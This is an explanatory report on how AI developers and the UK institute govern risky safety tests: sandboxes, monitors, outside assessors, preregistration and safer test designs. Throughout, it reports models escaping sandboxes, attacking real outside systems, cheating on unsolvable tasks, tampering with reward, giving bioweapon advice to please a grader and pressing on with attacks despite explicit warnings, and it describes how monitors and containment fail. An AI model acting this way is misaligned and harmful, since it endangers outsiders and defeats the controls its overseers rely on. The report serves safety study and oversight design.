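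*Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, Roberts's 2024 project for a course on AI governance, compares red-teaming with gain-of-function research. In both fields, people deliberately bring out dangerous abilities to learn how to guard against them. Roberts was struck that governments regulate the virus research heavily, while AI red-teaming had received only encouragement, and set out to see whether the similarity was more than superficial. The 2026 incidents make the comparison more convincing, since red-teamers' models have now harmed outsiders. An important difference is that a company can shut down its agents within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

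Other proposals would protect the AI systems themselves. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) are concerned that developers might create conscious systems, possibly by accident, and cause large numbers of them to suffer. They see little reason to think that any existing system is conscious, but they want research organisations to prepare by committing voluntarily and publicly to five principles. These cover research aims and procedures, knowledge sharing, and public communication. They think this work complements efforts to keep AI safe for people.

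Some people have also suggested an AI counterpart to the ethics boards that review studies of human subjects. These suggestions, too, are mostly about the models' possible welfare, including whether researchers should deceive the models, seek their consent or monitor them for signs of distress.

A board that protects AI systems and a committee that protects outsiders could disagree about the same test. Testing a model on replica internet services is safer for the public because the model attacks copies, but the test may work best if the model believes the copies are real. A welfare board might object to that deception. It might accept an open-internet test in which the model knew exactly what was happening, even though that test would put real companies at risk. Developers could ask one body to consider both kinds of harm, but it would need separate criteria for each.

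No AI developer appears to have a committee with outside members that can reject a test because a less hazardous design would answer the same question. After the June security alert at OpenAI, on-call staff advised letting the benchmark continue.

The UK institute, which tests models but doesn't develop them, has come closer to this kind of review with its new rule that testers must justify internet access. The rule covers only one design choice, and a written justification protects outsiders only if somebody can reject it. The institute could give that power to a person outside the test team without setting up a full committee.

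## The case for technical controls and the developer's own reviews

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute mainly changed their sandboxes, monitoring and internal approvals. None of them announced a committee to judge each test's design. A reasonable argument for their approach is that a committee relies on a description of the test, which can be wrong, as it would have been for Anthropic's supposedly offline machines. A blocked connection works even if nobody predicted what the model would try. On this view, somebody should still approve risky work, but the developer's own staff can do it at a few set points in a model's development.

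### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It concluded that it had been relying mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. On August 31, 2026, it published a set of practices, which it also follows internally, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. It singled out hacking tests because they reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times.

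The practices start with isolation, which means no internet access by default and a configuration check before every evaluation. The sandbox can still connect to the interface that runs the model, but testers keep the access keys outside the sandbox.

Before the first run, testers should also have the model attack the sandbox. The model looks for flaws in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial is itself hazardous, so Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

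Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, and write the limits on what the model may do into the prompt as instructions. During the run, a monitor with a description of those limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The monitor that Anthropic built for its own tests checks each action before it runs, so it can block an escape attempt. This speed matters because the malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached real systems within about an hour, and an alert half an hour after publication would probably have come too late for some of them.

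### Which of these rules leave a record

Some of Anthropic's practices are decisions about a test's design, and others are steps to take while running it. They also differ in how much someone examining the test a year later could learn from them.

| Practice | Kind of rule | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Design | The network settings, if the testers save them |
| Configuration check | Operation | None, unless somebody logs the result |
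| Attempted escape | Operation | A transcript and any flaws the model found |
| Solvable tasks | Design | A worked solution, if the testers keep it |
| Limits written as instructions | Design | The prompt itself |
| Monitor that ends a run | Operation | Alerts and stopped runs, but nothing for a violation it misses |

The written limits leave the most dependable record because they are part of the text the model receives. Anthropic's published practices don't require testers to keep the other records or explain why they chose a design.

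SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, warns that if a testing firm discovers it set up an environment wrongly three months earlier, it may lack the records to tell clients whether their tests used that environment. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records software companies keep of what they released, how they configured it and who approved it. With receipts, Anthropic might have found its January incident sooner. However, a receipt would cover only the design the testers used, not the ones they rejected.

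### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's development into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In the next stage its employees use the model for practical work, and in the last one the public gets access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

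OpenAI trusts a model's alignment least during research, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage. When employees later give the model wider access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and code, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, live monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards for releasing advanced models. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The November account says only that OpenAI's judgements about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group, so the group may never see some of them.

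The group therefore has less power than a US animal research committee, because the facility's officials can't overturn the committee's refusal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal because it doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft.

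The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the September guidelines, developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. They should also have a live monitor that alerts an on-call employee and pauses a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use by staff or the public.

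The stage reviews determine whether a model can advance, and the safety cases support decisions on whether a training run can continue. OpenAI does not describe either as assessing the design of an individual test. Hacking tests also tend to take place during the research stage, before the review that determines whether a model can leave it. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack might never have reached that review.

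OpenAI came nearer to judging individual designs in August, while recovering from the attack. It had paused research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could continue safely. This is close to what a committee would do, but OpenAI's own staff made the decisions, and they considered whether the work was safe, not whether another design would have done as well.

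### The UK institute's new rule on internet access

Since its July incident, AISI has required testers to justify internet access, which used to be standard in its hacking tests. It is also building finer controls into its practice networks, to restrict what an agent can reach while keeping the networks realistic, and adding monitors that can block an action during a run. Its general principle is that containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries.

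Under the old rule, the connection stayed on unless a tester thought to cut it, and the tester might then have had to defend the loss of realism. Now a tester who wants the connection has to give a reason, which should leave a record of at least one design choice. The incident report doesn't specify who judges the reason, or whether the tester has to explain why copies of the relevant websites would be inadequate.

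AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it made these changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the first phase of the work was complete and that most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, helped with the work. AISI says that, besides making technical changes, the work aims to improve decisions about the risks of testing.

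The pause lasted about two months, roughly as long as European authorities have to decide on an animal experiment. People often object that committees cause delay, but technical controls avoid delay only as long as the controls work.

A test that AISI reported in December shows how much the institute can learn from a simulated target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how AISI and the security company SpecterOps built the network of a fictional research firm, with well-defended machines and no planted route in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and told them to take control of the firm's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

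AISI had still misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Checking that the task could be solved would not have revealed this, because the error made the task easier. The error affected only the measurement, since the machines under attack belonged to a fictional company.

### Problems that nobody foresaw

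Reviewers can object only to dangers that somebody has thought of. In tests reported in July, AISI accidentally gave a model an unsolvable task. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt might have worked against weaker defences.

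A committee reading the plan for that test would have seen an ordinary hacking task. It could not have known about the error, and it probably would not have guessed that a model would leave the test and attack from outside. The alert didn't require anyone to know about the error or predict the attack. But it didn't lead the institute to redesign its tests in time, and agents in at least one test still had open internet access in late July.

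Developers can also search for unknown weaknesses before a model exploits them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research environment, escape their virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one), and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports findings of all three kinds, including new routes to the internet and ways out of virtual machines that OpenAI had already hardened. A committee probably would not have found these by reading a test plan.

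The findings also show that strong containment can still fail. In September a research model in training used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

### Thousands of runs

Controls also scale better than human judgement. Spending five minutes on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would take one person almost six years of full-time work, whereas an automatic monitor can check every run as it happens. A committee would approve a design once and then have to trust that each run followed it.

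Several imperfect controls together can be much stronger than one. Suppose a model escapes the sandbox in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. A test with 10,000 runs would then have a 63% chance of at least one unnoticed escape, compared with near certainty without the monitor. A third control that stopped nine out of ten of the remaining cases would reduce the chance to about 10%.

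Real failures are often not independent. One wrong network setting can expose every run at once, as it did in Anthropic's tests, and a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding the escape from the monitor. Monitors also miss things. AISI used one to count how often five models cheated in its hacking tests and found rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, but it treats these as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

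People also have to act on an alert, and at OpenAI in June they did not. The company has since made intervention faster. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. By November, a central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding to give that order may now be the slowest step.

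Government agencies have mostly endorsed this approach. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should let an agent contact only approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should start or resume an evaluation only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

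The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November, is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests. It advises them to have staff work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools and permissions, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI wants to help develop good practice for developers, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is not trying to impose requirements.

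### Outside assessors at OpenAI

If a developer reviews its own tests, outsiders need a way to check how well it does so. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get unreleased versions of models, source code, test data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

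Transluce, whose task is the most relevant to test design, will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training and look for gaps or possible improvements. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

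Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask the team to leave out confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

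Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

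The missing messages could matter a lot for test design because teams often settle details informally. An assessor who sees only the finished documents may never learn that somebody suggested a safer version and a colleague rejected it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes "methodology review", in which outside assessors have commented on the frameworks and evidence that a developer uses to assess risk. Such a reviewer could point out that a test is needlessly dangerous, and a developer that cares about its reputation might listen. But the published terms of the new programme don't give assessors the power to stop a test.

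### Whether the hazardous test was needed

Suppose the payroll team wants to run its hacking test on the open internet. Under Anthropic's practices, the team would need an exception to do this with an unreleased model, and Anthropic would work with the team to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that exceeded its limits. A team with a very good monitor could pass without explaining why saved copies of web pages would not be enough. OpenAI's stage reviews and the US agencies' practices have the same gap, because they address whether the protections are adequate and the remaining risk is acceptable.

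Supporters of controls reply that if the containment works, an unnecessary test wastes some computing power but harms nobody, so testers should spend their time improving containment rather than arguing about whether the test was necessary. This is convincing for a set of written questions, but less so for a capable model with a live connection, given that OpenAI's own models found ways out of hardened machines.

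Changing the design can also reduce the risk more than adding another control. In the example with a sandbox and a monitor, 10,000 runs had a 63% chance of an unnoticed escape, and a third control reduced it to about 10%. If 200 runs would answer the question, the chance of an unnoticed escape is about 2% with only the original two controls. The people who build the third control may not ask how many runs the testers need.

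A developer could build that question into its controls. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to run tests in steps. Testers would start with simulated networks and replica services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval. A team would need a reason to move up a step, which it could explain in a paragraph. The developer's own safety staff could review that paragraph within a day, although they would be judging a risk to outsiders on behalf of a company that wants the result.

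## Does registering a plan make safety results more trustworthy?

Supporters of registration expect a time-stamped plan to stop developers from reporting only the version of a test that looks best. Sandboxes and monitors can make a test safer, but they don't prevent this. Nobody appears to have compared registered AI safety tests with similar unregistered ones, partly because, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, hardly anyone registers them. The evidence comes mainly from that paper, itself a registered study, and from medicine and psychology, where registration has a longer history.

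### A registered study of 60,112 answers

David Gringras of Harvard University posted *Safety Under Scaffolding* in March 2026 and revised it in October. The paper tests whether a model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. Gringras gave 2,617 questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The questions came from benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals.

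Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and a margin of two percentage points, within which a change would count as negligible. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. All three declines were statistically significant. Without the margin, a researcher could have chosen to call the two small declines harmful or negligible after seeing which better suited the paper. Under the registered rule, both are negligible, and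 only the map-reduce decline is large enough to matter.

Gringras had also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks. Only the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy held up. An unregistered paper could easily have left out the other three.

### How much the analysis can change the answer

Gringras repeated the analysis in many reasonable ways to see how much the results depended on analytic choices. The main set of 18 combinations came from three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models, and two ways of treating answers that the software couldn't read. Map-reduce significantly lowered measured safety in all 18. A wider exploratory set varied nine choices to give 384 combinations, of which 256 included map-reduce. It lowered measured safety in 249 of those, significantly so in 233. This result would have been credible without a registered plan, because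 almost any honest analysis would have found it.

For the critic, the main analysis found a small decline in safety, but 74.2% of the exploratory combinations found a significant improvement. A researcher who wanted to promote a critic or warn against one could have found a defensible analysis to support either position.

The choice of scoring method mattered even more. For the refusal questions, Gringras had registered an AI model to judge each answer. An earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, and the two methods agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict. Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings, and the phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four. A change in DeepSeek's answers that the paper calls "boundary softening" went from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6. The measured rate of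 information leaking between parts of a scaffold went from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding, a drop in needless refusals under map-reduce, barely changed.

Registration settles which scoring method counts, but it doesn't make a bad method better. The registered judge could still be wrong, even though a second AI model agreed with it on about 95% of a sample.

The same study shows that registering a plan does little by itself to make researchers follow it. Gringras departed from the plan by using the phrase-matching program, and released a public version of the paper that used it before going back to the registered judge. The revised paper logs nine points where the work departed from or went beyond the plan, four of which are now resolved. Gringras changed the main statistical model, added a sixth AI model, and ran far fewer combinations than the 1,000 to 2,000 planned. The first set of "sycophancy"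 questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras added a proper set in an addendum and kept the old one as a control.

Researchers can also register the wrong measure. For example, map-reduce changed resistance to sycophancy by only 0.4 points on average across models. But Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 got better by 18.8, so the average doesn't show how much either model changed.

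*Safety Under Scaffolding* is therefore good evidence that the problem exists in AI testing, but weaker evidence that registering a plan helps, because there is no unregistered version of the study to compare it with.

### Heart trials and psychology papers

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes in advance.

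The later trials' other results suggest that registration contributed to the drop in reported successes. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48–56%), about the same share as before registration.

Kaplan and Irvin stress that the comparison still can't show that registration caused the drop. Registration began for every trial at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin did find that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, which is evidence against the explanation that later trials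 compared drugs with stronger alternatives.

Psychology has a stricter form of registration called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

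Some of that gap may come from the kinds of hypotheses people submit as registered reports. But a 96% success rate would be hard to explain even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only about 80% would have succeeded. Failures were being filtered out, perhaps because authors tried several analyses or journals declined dull results. A registered report guards against both.

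Ordinary preregistration, in which authors file a plan and a journal decides later whether to publish, has a less impressive record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group, but found 69% there and 68% in the unregistered group.

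The comparison by van den Akker and colleagues may have missed a real difference in how often preregistered and other studies report positive results, because it used different counting rules for each group. For preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly every result not labelled as a check or as exploratory, including minor ones that were less likely to be positive. Two earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results in registered work, but they mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistration. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful to begin with, which makes any difference hard to interpret.

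The studies differed more clearly in size. The median preregistered study had 216 participants, compared with 116 for the median unregistered one. Researchers calculated in advance how many participants they needed in more than half of the preregistered studies, compared with 23% of the others.

This may be the more useful finding for AI safety, because developers testing for a dangerous ability usually hope not to find it, whereas psychologists usually hope to find an effect. If registration worked for safety tests, worrying results would become more common, and the main thing to guard against would be a test too small to find anything. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts has about a 10% chance of never succeeding in 116 attempts, and about a 1% chance in 216.

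### Departures that readers don't hear about

A plan makes a paper more credible only if the authors follow it or admit where they didn't. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked early papers in *Psychological Science* that had earned a badge for preregistration. Of 27 studies with usable plans, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that wasn't fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data.

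Many of these departures were probably harmless. Some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion, and others thought details such as removing duplicate internet addresses were too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues did not measure whether the departures changed any conclusions, and they don't treat them as evidence of cheating. Their sample was small and came from the first years of the practice. They cite a later review of 20 gambling studies that found undisclosed departures in 65% of them and some improvement over time.

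Medicine has older and firmer rules, but its trials still often depart from their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of these, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. The trials reported only 55% of their planned secondary outcomes correctly, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

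Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had broken. Some editors misunderstood the standard, which allows changes as long as authors declare them.

Such departures don't look random. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected results. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

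Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, and few readers would take that long. An AI developer's plan would need an assigned checker too, such as a government institute. The checker would have some advantages over a medical editor, because an AI test can leave a complete record of its prompts, settings and outputs, and much of the comparison could be automated.

### Adapting the test to the model

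The most practical objection is that committing to a plan can weaken elicitation. A prompt that testers choose in June may work poorly on the model they test in September, and a test that follows the plan would then understate the danger.

Vaccaro allows plans to include rules for reacting to pilot results. These rules deal with problems that testers can foresee, but not with a clever idea that somebody has in the last week of testing.

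In a capability test, a success counts even if nobody planned the method, as long as the model didn't find a leaked answer. The plan therefore only needs to restrict changes that would make the model look safer. It would set a minimum amount of effort. Testers could add any method that raised the score, but they would have to disclose and explain any dropped prompt, shorter run or excluded success.

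The plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding* allowed models in scaffolds up to 2,048 tokens of output, but a configuration error cut this to 1,024. A reader without the plan would have no way to notice a mistake like that.

This one-way rule doesn't work for tests of tendencies, where an unplanned change can mislead in either direction. Testers still need to finalize the scenarios for these tests before they start counting.

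### Surprises

Much of what people know about misbehaving models came from testers exploring without a set plan. A critic of registration might fear that testers will stop exploring this way, or that readers will dismiss whatever they find.

The most striking result in *Safety Under Scaffolding* was unexpected. Gringras noticed that map-reduce removed the multiple-choice options from most of the smaller questions it created, and wondered whether the format mattered more than the scaffold. A follow-up experiment tested five models on 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The models resisted sycophancy 33.7% of the time with multiple-choice questions and 53.3% with open-ended ones, although Gringras had to score the two formats by different methods. Gringras fixed the design before running this experiment but still labels it exploratory, because the idea came from earlier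 data. The registered study did not prevent this discovery and arguably led to it.

Vaccaro replies more generally that researchers can report anything they stumble on, as long as they label it and then confirm it in a new registered study. Some evidence also suggests that planning doesn't make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports as more rigorous than 57 comparable ordinary papers, and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

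Safety teams, unlike psychologists, may need to respond to an alarming result before anyone has time to confirm it. If a tester finds a way to make a model help with a nerve agent, the label "exploratory" is no reason to wait. Registration should raise the standard of evidence for claims that a model is safe, while leaving people free to act on warnings.

Another objection, which Vaccaro quotes from Horton and colleagues, is that registration has little benefit when an AI experiment costs a dollar, takes 30 seconds and is easy to repeat. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a convenient result, and that publishing the final version's code doesn't reveal earlier versions. The objection is even weaker for dangerous-capability tests, which outsiders can rarely repeat.

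### Dangerous ideas, gaps and silences

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a registry for the whole field. Researchers would submit their plans, and a linked journal would ideally guarantee to publish the results regardless of outcome. Other researchers could then avoid repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of negative results that no person would have time to read.

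The post then raises several objections to its own idea and ends up arguing against it. A negative result is of little use if the researchers did the work badly, so competent people would have to review submissions, and they may have better things to do. Writing up failures takes time and earns little credit. Some safety work would stay private anyway. The post instead recommends cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and senior researchers speaking in favour of publishing them.

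Most of these drawbacks would be smaller for a developer's own safety tests. The developer already has to write up many of these tests, they are fewer than research projects, and their results affect release decisions. The point about competence still applies fully, because a report that the model couldn't do something is reassuring only if readers can judge how well the testers tried to get it to.

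The post's objections about secrecy are harder to dismiss. A public registry might draw attention to dangerous research, but if it left that research out, a novice might notice the gap and work out what belonged there. The post concedes that this argument may be too broad, since it would also count against any clear overview of the field.

Sealing a plan or delaying its publication deals with most of this, and with the risk that test questions enter training data, as long as someone trustworthy reads the plan before the test.

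A subtler problem is that people will draw conclusions if a developer publicly registers a test and never reports the result. Suppose 20% of such tests turn out badly, and the developer withholds 90% of the bad results but only 10% of the good ones. Then 18% of all tests are bad and withheld, and 8% are good and withheld. When a report is missing, the probability that the result was bad is 18/26, or about 69%, which could help a thief decide which model to steal.

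The developer can prevent this by deciding what to publish before it knows the result. If it withholds the details of every test of a certain kind, whether the results are good or bad, the probability stays at 20% when a report is missing. The government institute holding the plan would still get the full result. The public would miss some good news, though, and a developer with a good score will be tempted to publish it anyway. Each such exception makes the remaining missing reports stronger evidence of bad results.

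### Plans too vague to break

A team could register a plan to "elicit the model's capabilities with reasonable effort" and then do whatever it liked. Seven of the 38 plans in Claesen and colleagues' sample lacked basic details, and six of those seven didn't specify a statistical analysis. When a plan was merely loose, they gave its authors the benefit of the doubt, so a vague plan could appear to have been followed more closely than a precise one.

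Templates seem to help. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude some plans, but none of the seven written on a template, although seven is a small number. They also recommend that reviewers compare the plan with the finished paper. For a safety test, it would be even better if someone also read the plan before the test and asked what would count as breaking each line. That question has a clear answer for "three people will spend 40 hours each on improving the prompt", but not for "reasonable effort".

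The same applies to plans for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* recommends fixed limits on which models qualify, such as a maximum price per token or a minimum benchmark score, and a rule for abandoning a model that gives too many unusable answers. Otherwise a researcher could keep rejecting new models until one gave the desired result.

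A precise plan covers only one of many reasonable versions of a test. Testers can address this by registering a set of versions and a rule for combining their results, as Vaccaro suggests. For example, a cautious developer might register five prompts and commit to judging the model by the most worrying result.

### Which tests gain most

Uplift studies would probably benefit most from registration. Like clinical trials, they use human participants, measure many outcomes and are too expensive to repeat casually, so the evidence for registration is most relevant to them. Planning the number of participants is especially important because a small study can easily miss a real increase in danger.

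Registration would help almost as much with claims that a new model behaves better than the last one. These claims often rest on many measures and on AI judges, and the developer wants the new model to come out ahead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also found that changing the scoring method could reverse a result. Registering the scenarios, the judge and the main comparison would take the developer little effort.

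Registering a plan makes a test of dangerous abilities a good deal more trustworthy when the score is low and the developer wants to rely on it. It helps much less when the score is high, since a plan would add little to the evidence in the logs of a successful break-in.

Registering a plan helps open-ended red-teaming least, because the purpose of red-teaming is to find things that nobody thought to put in a plan. It also adds little to a public benchmark with fixed questions and scoring once the model is released, because a sceptic can run the benchmark again.

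## Is there usually a less hazardous test that tells as much?

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety tests to see how often a less hazardous design could have answered the same question well enough. The evidence comes from a few tests that developers and the UK institute ran in safer forms. Registering a plan doesn't make a test safer. A rule that favours less hazardous designs could, but only if such designs are available.

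| Safer design | Hazard it reduces | What testers lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Sealed environment** | Contact with outside systems, as long as the seal holds | Skills that depend on live information, tools or people |
| **Tool calls simulated by another model** | Any real effect of the model's actions | Whether an attack would work; realism, if the model notices |
| **Weaker or earlier model** | The abilities that make an escape likely | Direct evidence about the new model |
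| **Harmless stand-in task** | Dangerous products and knowledge | Assurance that the result carries over to the real task |
| **Fewer runs** | Chances for an accident | Rare behaviour, and precision |
| **Safeguards partly on** | Whatever the remaining safeguards block | What the model would have done next |

A sealed network is the natural first choice for measuring a model's skill. As in the payroll team's two-stage plan, a high score shows that the model has the skill, but a low one may only mean that the network lacked something useful. Testers can look for signs of this by checking the transcripts for things the model searched for and couldn't find.

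Testers can also replace the computers with a second model that generates the response to each command. Because the second model's responses determine whether an attack succeeds, this design suits tests of willingness better than tests of skill.

### A deliberately flawed model in a simulated world

Anthropic used simulated tool calls to test whether training in reinforcement learning environments that let a model earn reward by cheating could have helped cause the 2026 incidents. It trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In the simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons.

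One scenario was a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. The task had no honest solution, and the prompt included a warning that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. Anthropic deliberately made the break-ins easy so that a lack of skill wouldn't hide a willingness to attack. The specially trained model, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

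The simulation was good enough to test whether cheating in training makes a model more willing to attack, because Anthropic could compare models that all faced the same imperfect simulator. Real servers probably wouldn't have changed the practical conclusion, which was to find and remove flawed environments. One hazard remained, since Anthropic had to create a badly behaved model and keep it contained.

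The zeros for the ordinary models are less useful, because one of those models, Mythos 5, had already attacked real systems in a different test. In another set of simulated hacking exercises, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. The program that ran the exercises also actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

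### Replaying the UK institute's incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe how the UK institute recreated its own July incident without using the internet. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the open-source project. They removed misleading words such as "persona", added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator answered its commands.

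With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of 2,250 replays, though Opus 5.5 never continued it.

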